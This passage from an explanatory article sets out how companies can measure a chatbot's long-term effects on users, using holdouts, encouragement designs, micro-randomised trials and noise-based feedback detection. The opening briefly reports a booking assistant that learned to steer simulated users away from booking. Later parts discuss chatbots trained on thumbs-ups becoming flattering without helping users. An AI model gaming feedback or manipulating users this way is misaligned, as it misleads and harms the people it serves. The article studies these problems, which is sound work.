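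This is strong evidence for collecting ratings later if users will have learned the truth by then, but it is weaker evidence for subjects like health or relationships. A customer can check a television's resolution, but someone who feels better a month after taking a chatbot's advice doesn't know how they would have felt without it. People who still hold a false belief will also keep rating the advice highly. Participants who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating, so that rating would not have revealed whether a chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. Training on later ratings could encourage chatbots to do that, much as the booking assistant in the experiment with simulated users learned to steer people away from booking.

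A delayed rating is also no longer a held-out outcome if the company trains on it, as Liang and colleagues did. They checked their result with a separate measure of the decision's value, based on whether the product met the requirement and how much it cost.

### Encouraging people at random

A company sometimes can't withhold a chatbot from users because everyone already has it. *Adaptive Experimentation When You Can't Experiment* (2024) describes the usual solution, an encouragement design. The company encourages a randomly chosen group of users to use the chatbot, and everyone remains free to use it or not.

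Suppose a random half of users get a message suggesting that they try a support chatbot. In that half 40% use it, compared with 20% of the others, and average mood is 0.5 points higher. The message changed the behaviour of 20% of people, so if it had no other effect, those people must account for the whole difference. The effect of the chatbot on them is

0.5 / (0.40 − 0.20) = 2.5 points.

The calculation compares everyone who got the message with everyone who didn't. People who would have used the chatbot anyway and people who never would are equally common in both groups, so they cancel out. This removes the bias that makes comparisons between users and non-users unreliable.

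The result depends on two assumptions besides random assignment. The first is that the message doesn't put anyone off using the chatbot, which *Generalized Encouragement-Based Instrumental Variables for Counterfactual Regression* (Wu, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) calls monotonicity. The second, known as exclusion, is that the message affects mood only by getting people to use the chatbot.

A reminder can easily break the exclusion assumption. "Feeling stressed? Our chatbot is here to help" might prompt someone to go for a walk or ring a friend. If the message alone raises everyone's mood by 0.2 points, only 0.3 of the 0.5-point difference comes from the chatbot. Dividing by the 0.2 difference in chatbot use gives a true effect of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 points, but the analyst would report 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The division turns the message's 0.2-point effect into a 1-point error. *Sharp Testable Implications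 of Encouragement Designs* (2024) gives a similar example from Head Start, an American preschool programme. The offer of a place might make parents more aware of the benefits of preschool and lead them to send their child to a different one. A message about one chatbot could also send people to another.

Companies can reduce this problem by sending the other half a similar message that doesn't mention the chatbot, such as "Feeling stressed? Take a moment for yourself." Both halves then get a reminder to look after themselves, but only one hears about the chatbot.

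The main drawback is the large sample required. If the message moves 20% of people, the company needs 1,570 / 0.2² = 39,250 people per group to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations on those who respond. If it moved 40%, the company would need only about 9,800. *Adaptive Instrument Design for Indirect Experiments* (2023) therefore suggests choosing the wording and timing of messages strategically.

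The estimate also applies only to people whom a message can persuade, so it doesn't directly measure the effect on those who chat for hours a day without being asked. But encouragement leaves people free to choose, which is an advantage over trials that instruct everyone to chat daily. Having that choice could change the result, since *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) argues that the benefit of emotional support from AI depends on people wanting it.

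### Randomising each decision

A micro-randomised trial repeatedly and randomly assigns treatments to the same person. For example, each time a student gets stuck, a tutoring bot might choose at random between giving a hint and giving the full answer. Since the choice doesn't depend on the student's mood or ability, these can't explain a difference in what happens next. The average difference, called the causal excursion effect, is the effect of changing one decision while earlier decisions stay as they were.

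*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) used this design in a course with 25 psychotherapy students. The students practised on simulated patients, and after each session the system randomly assigned them one of four review activities. The activities differed in whether they included AI feedback and whether students reflected on particular replies or the whole session.

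Students rated how much they learned at 5.90 out of 7 on average when the activity combined AI feedback with reflection on particular replies, and at 4.61 when it included neither, a difference of 1.29 (0.29 to 2.29). But after the combined activity, which they rated highest, students used strong questions less in their next practice session (−0.129 on an automatic score, −0.25 to −0.01). Louie and colleagues suggest that students may have been trying out other techniques that the score doesn't cover. The result could also be due to chance, because the researchers made twelve comparisons, testing three activities against the baseline on four skills. The ratings are also incomplete, since students gave them after only 91 of 171 sessions. Still, the automatic score didn't depend on students' opinions, and it did not support their favourable ratings.

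With only 25 students, an ordinary trial would have had little chance of detecting an effect. Repeated randomisation provides more information from a small group because researchers can compare each person under different conditions. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) provides sample-size calculations for trials with several treatment options and a yes-or-no result.

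However, the design mainly identifies short-run effects. Suppose full answers help 90% of students finish the current exercise and hints help only 60%, but every full answer lowers the final exam score by half a mark. After 40 coin tosses, the average student has had 20 full answers and lost 10 marks. The trial would show a 30-percentage-point advantage for full answers. It would not detect the lost marks because every student received both kinds of help, so the gradual harm affects both sides of the comparison.

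The exam marks contain some information about the harm, because a few students will have had 26 full answers by chance and others only 14. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) extends the analysis to long-term outcomes such as these. But most students will have had close to 20, so detecting the harm this way requires far more students than a trial that gives each student only hints or only full answers.

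Repeated experiments can also annoy people. Gazi and colleagues warn that the risk of harming people, burdening them or making them give up on the system limits experimentation. A company should randomise only between options it would be willing to give anyone.

### Adding small random changes

None of these designs measures the feedback loop itself. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2014) describes a method developed at Google to do this. The method adds a little random noise to a model's predictions before the rest of the system acts on them, then checks whether the noise affects the model's next predictions. Because the noise is unrelated to anything else, an effect means that the predictions must be influencing the data they are based on.

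Suppose a chatbot estimates each month, from that month's chats, how much each user likes warm replies, on a scale from 0 to 10. It writes more warmly to people with high scores. The company keeps the true estimate *ŷ<sub>t</sub>* on file but has the chatbot act on *ŷ<sub>t</sub>* + *ν*, where *ν* is random noise. If the influence is linear, its strength is

*θ* = cov(*ŷ*<sub>*t*+1</sub>, *ν*) / var(*ν*).

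If *θ* = 0.3, raising a user's score by 1 point at random raises their score the next month by 0.3 points on average, so the chatbot has created some of the taste it then measures. A plain correlation between the two months' scores couldn't show this, because tastes tend to persist anyway.

The standard error of the estimated influence, *θ*, is roughly the spread of next month's scores divided by the spread of the noise and by √*n*, where *n* is the number of users. If the scores have a spread of 2, the noise has a spread of 0.5 and there are 10,000 users, the standard error is 2 / (0.5 × 100) = 0.04, so an influence of 0.3 would be easy to detect. Adding more noise makes the estimate more precise but makes the chatbot suit its users less well. In a simulation in *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015), a moderate amount of noise worked best for estimating the feedback and subtracting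 it from later predictions.

Researchers can use the method without knowing how the feedback arises, which is useful in a large system where many models use each other's outputs. The evidence for it is limited, though. Wager and colleagues added artificial feedback to historical search engine data and tested the method on the result. It recovered the approximate shape of the feedback, even though the feedback violated the method's assumption that feedback simply adds to the prediction. This shows that the method can find a known feedback loop, but it doesn't show how well the method works on a live chatbot.

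For chatbots, it also misses influence that spreads to all users. If one user's warmer replies lead to ratings that make the shared model warmer for everyone, people with high and low noise are affected equally. *θ* measures the strength of the influence but not whether it is good for people.

### Cost, delay, privacy and withheld help

Companies can reasonably object that these studies cost money. Zhao and colleagues paid $22.25 to people who completed every survey, and at that rate two groups of 1,570 would cost about $70,000. That is little for a company with millions of users but a lot for a small one. Sigerson and colleagues also mention engineering and maintenance costs, but report broad agreement that even a few long-run experiments can be very valuable. A company doesn't need a holdout for every update if one a year shows whether its everyday metrics can be trusted.

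The holdout is also the best answer to the complaint that outcomes arrive too late. The company may have replaced the chatbot several times before a six-month result is in, but the holdout tests how the company trains and chooses versions, which probably hasn't changed as much.

The experts at the workshop agreed that short and long experiments usually show effects in the same direction. At Netflix, results after two weeks and two months would have led to the same launch decision in 95% of 200 tests. Exceptions were more common for changes to the quality of content. When Facebook removed some of its rules against clickbait and similar content for a random group of users, they were more active after a month but less active after two years. Making a chatbot more flattering seems more like adding clickbait than moving a button, so a short test is less reassuring. These long-term results also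 measure activity, which may not reflect how much users benefit, even after two years.

Privacy is a stronger objection to reading conversations than to running a holdout. A company can compare average mood in two groups by storing each person's group and questionnaire answers, without keeping their conversations. Researchers who need conversations can have software classify them. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) did this with more than 3 million chats in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. But privacy rules can worsen selection bias. Sharma and colleagues had to study long-term trends in chats that users had chosen to rate, because Anthropic keeps ordinary chats for a shorter time. A survey that asks for consent also covers only people who agree, but the comparison between groups is still fair if the company assigns people to them after they agree.

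The most serious objection to a holdout is that it may deny people something useful. A limited waiting period is easy to defend while nobody knows whether the chatbot helps, but harder to defend for a mental health chatbot that has already done better than a waiting list. The company should then compare the chatbot with another form of help, or compare the latest version with a frozen one so that nobody goes without. An independent group can also check for serious harm during the trial and stop it under rules set in advance. The deactivation design avoids the problem because people agree to stop using the chatbot for a short time and are paid for it.

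### A plan for a support chatbot

Suppose a university offers its students a chatbot for stress and low mood. The company behind it updates the model every month using thumbs-ups and return visits. For a one-term study, 12,000 students have signed up. The reserved outcome is a standard mood questionnaire at the start and end of term. An independent team runs it, and the company doesn't see the results until the term ends.

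Before anyone has access, the team randomly assigns 2,000 students to the updated chatbot, 2,000 to a version frozen in September and 2,000 to wait until next term. All students can still use the university's counselling service and a crisis line. At the end, the team surveys every student, whether or not they used the chatbot, and phones a random sample of those who don't reply. If 80% respond, each group will have 1,600 responses, just over the 1,570 needed in each group to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations.

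The other 6,000 students get the updated chatbot and take part in the smaller experiments. The company trains the chatbot only on data from these 6,000, so students in the three main groups can't influence each other's version.

| Part of the plan | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Updated chatbot against waiting group | Does offering the chatbot improve mood? |
| Updated chatbot against frozen version | Have this term's updates helped? |
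| Ratings requested at random, two weeks after a chat | Do students still think the advice was good after trying it? |
| A coin toss after each chat: breathing exercise or none | Does the exercise improve mood the next day? |
| Random noise in each student's warmth score | Is the chatbot creating the tastes it responds to? |

The plan doesn't need a separate encouragement message, because giving students access serves the same purpose. Suppose half the students with access use the chatbot, the waiting group can't use it, and access raises average mood by 0.15 standard deviations. The effect on those who use it is then 0.15/0.5 = 0.30 standard deviations. This assumes that access makes no difference to students who never open the chatbot, and that the waiting students don't use a similar one. The final survey should therefore ask about use of other chatbots.

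Suppose the 0.15 has a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.22. Suppose also that students with the updated version give 20% more thumbs-ups than students with the frozen one, but their mood differs by only 0.01 (−0.06 to 0.08) and their ratings two weeks later are the same. The university would have good reason to keep the chatbot. The company would have learned that a term of training on feedback raised thumbs-ups with little or no benefit to students' mood, and that it should look for a better training signal.
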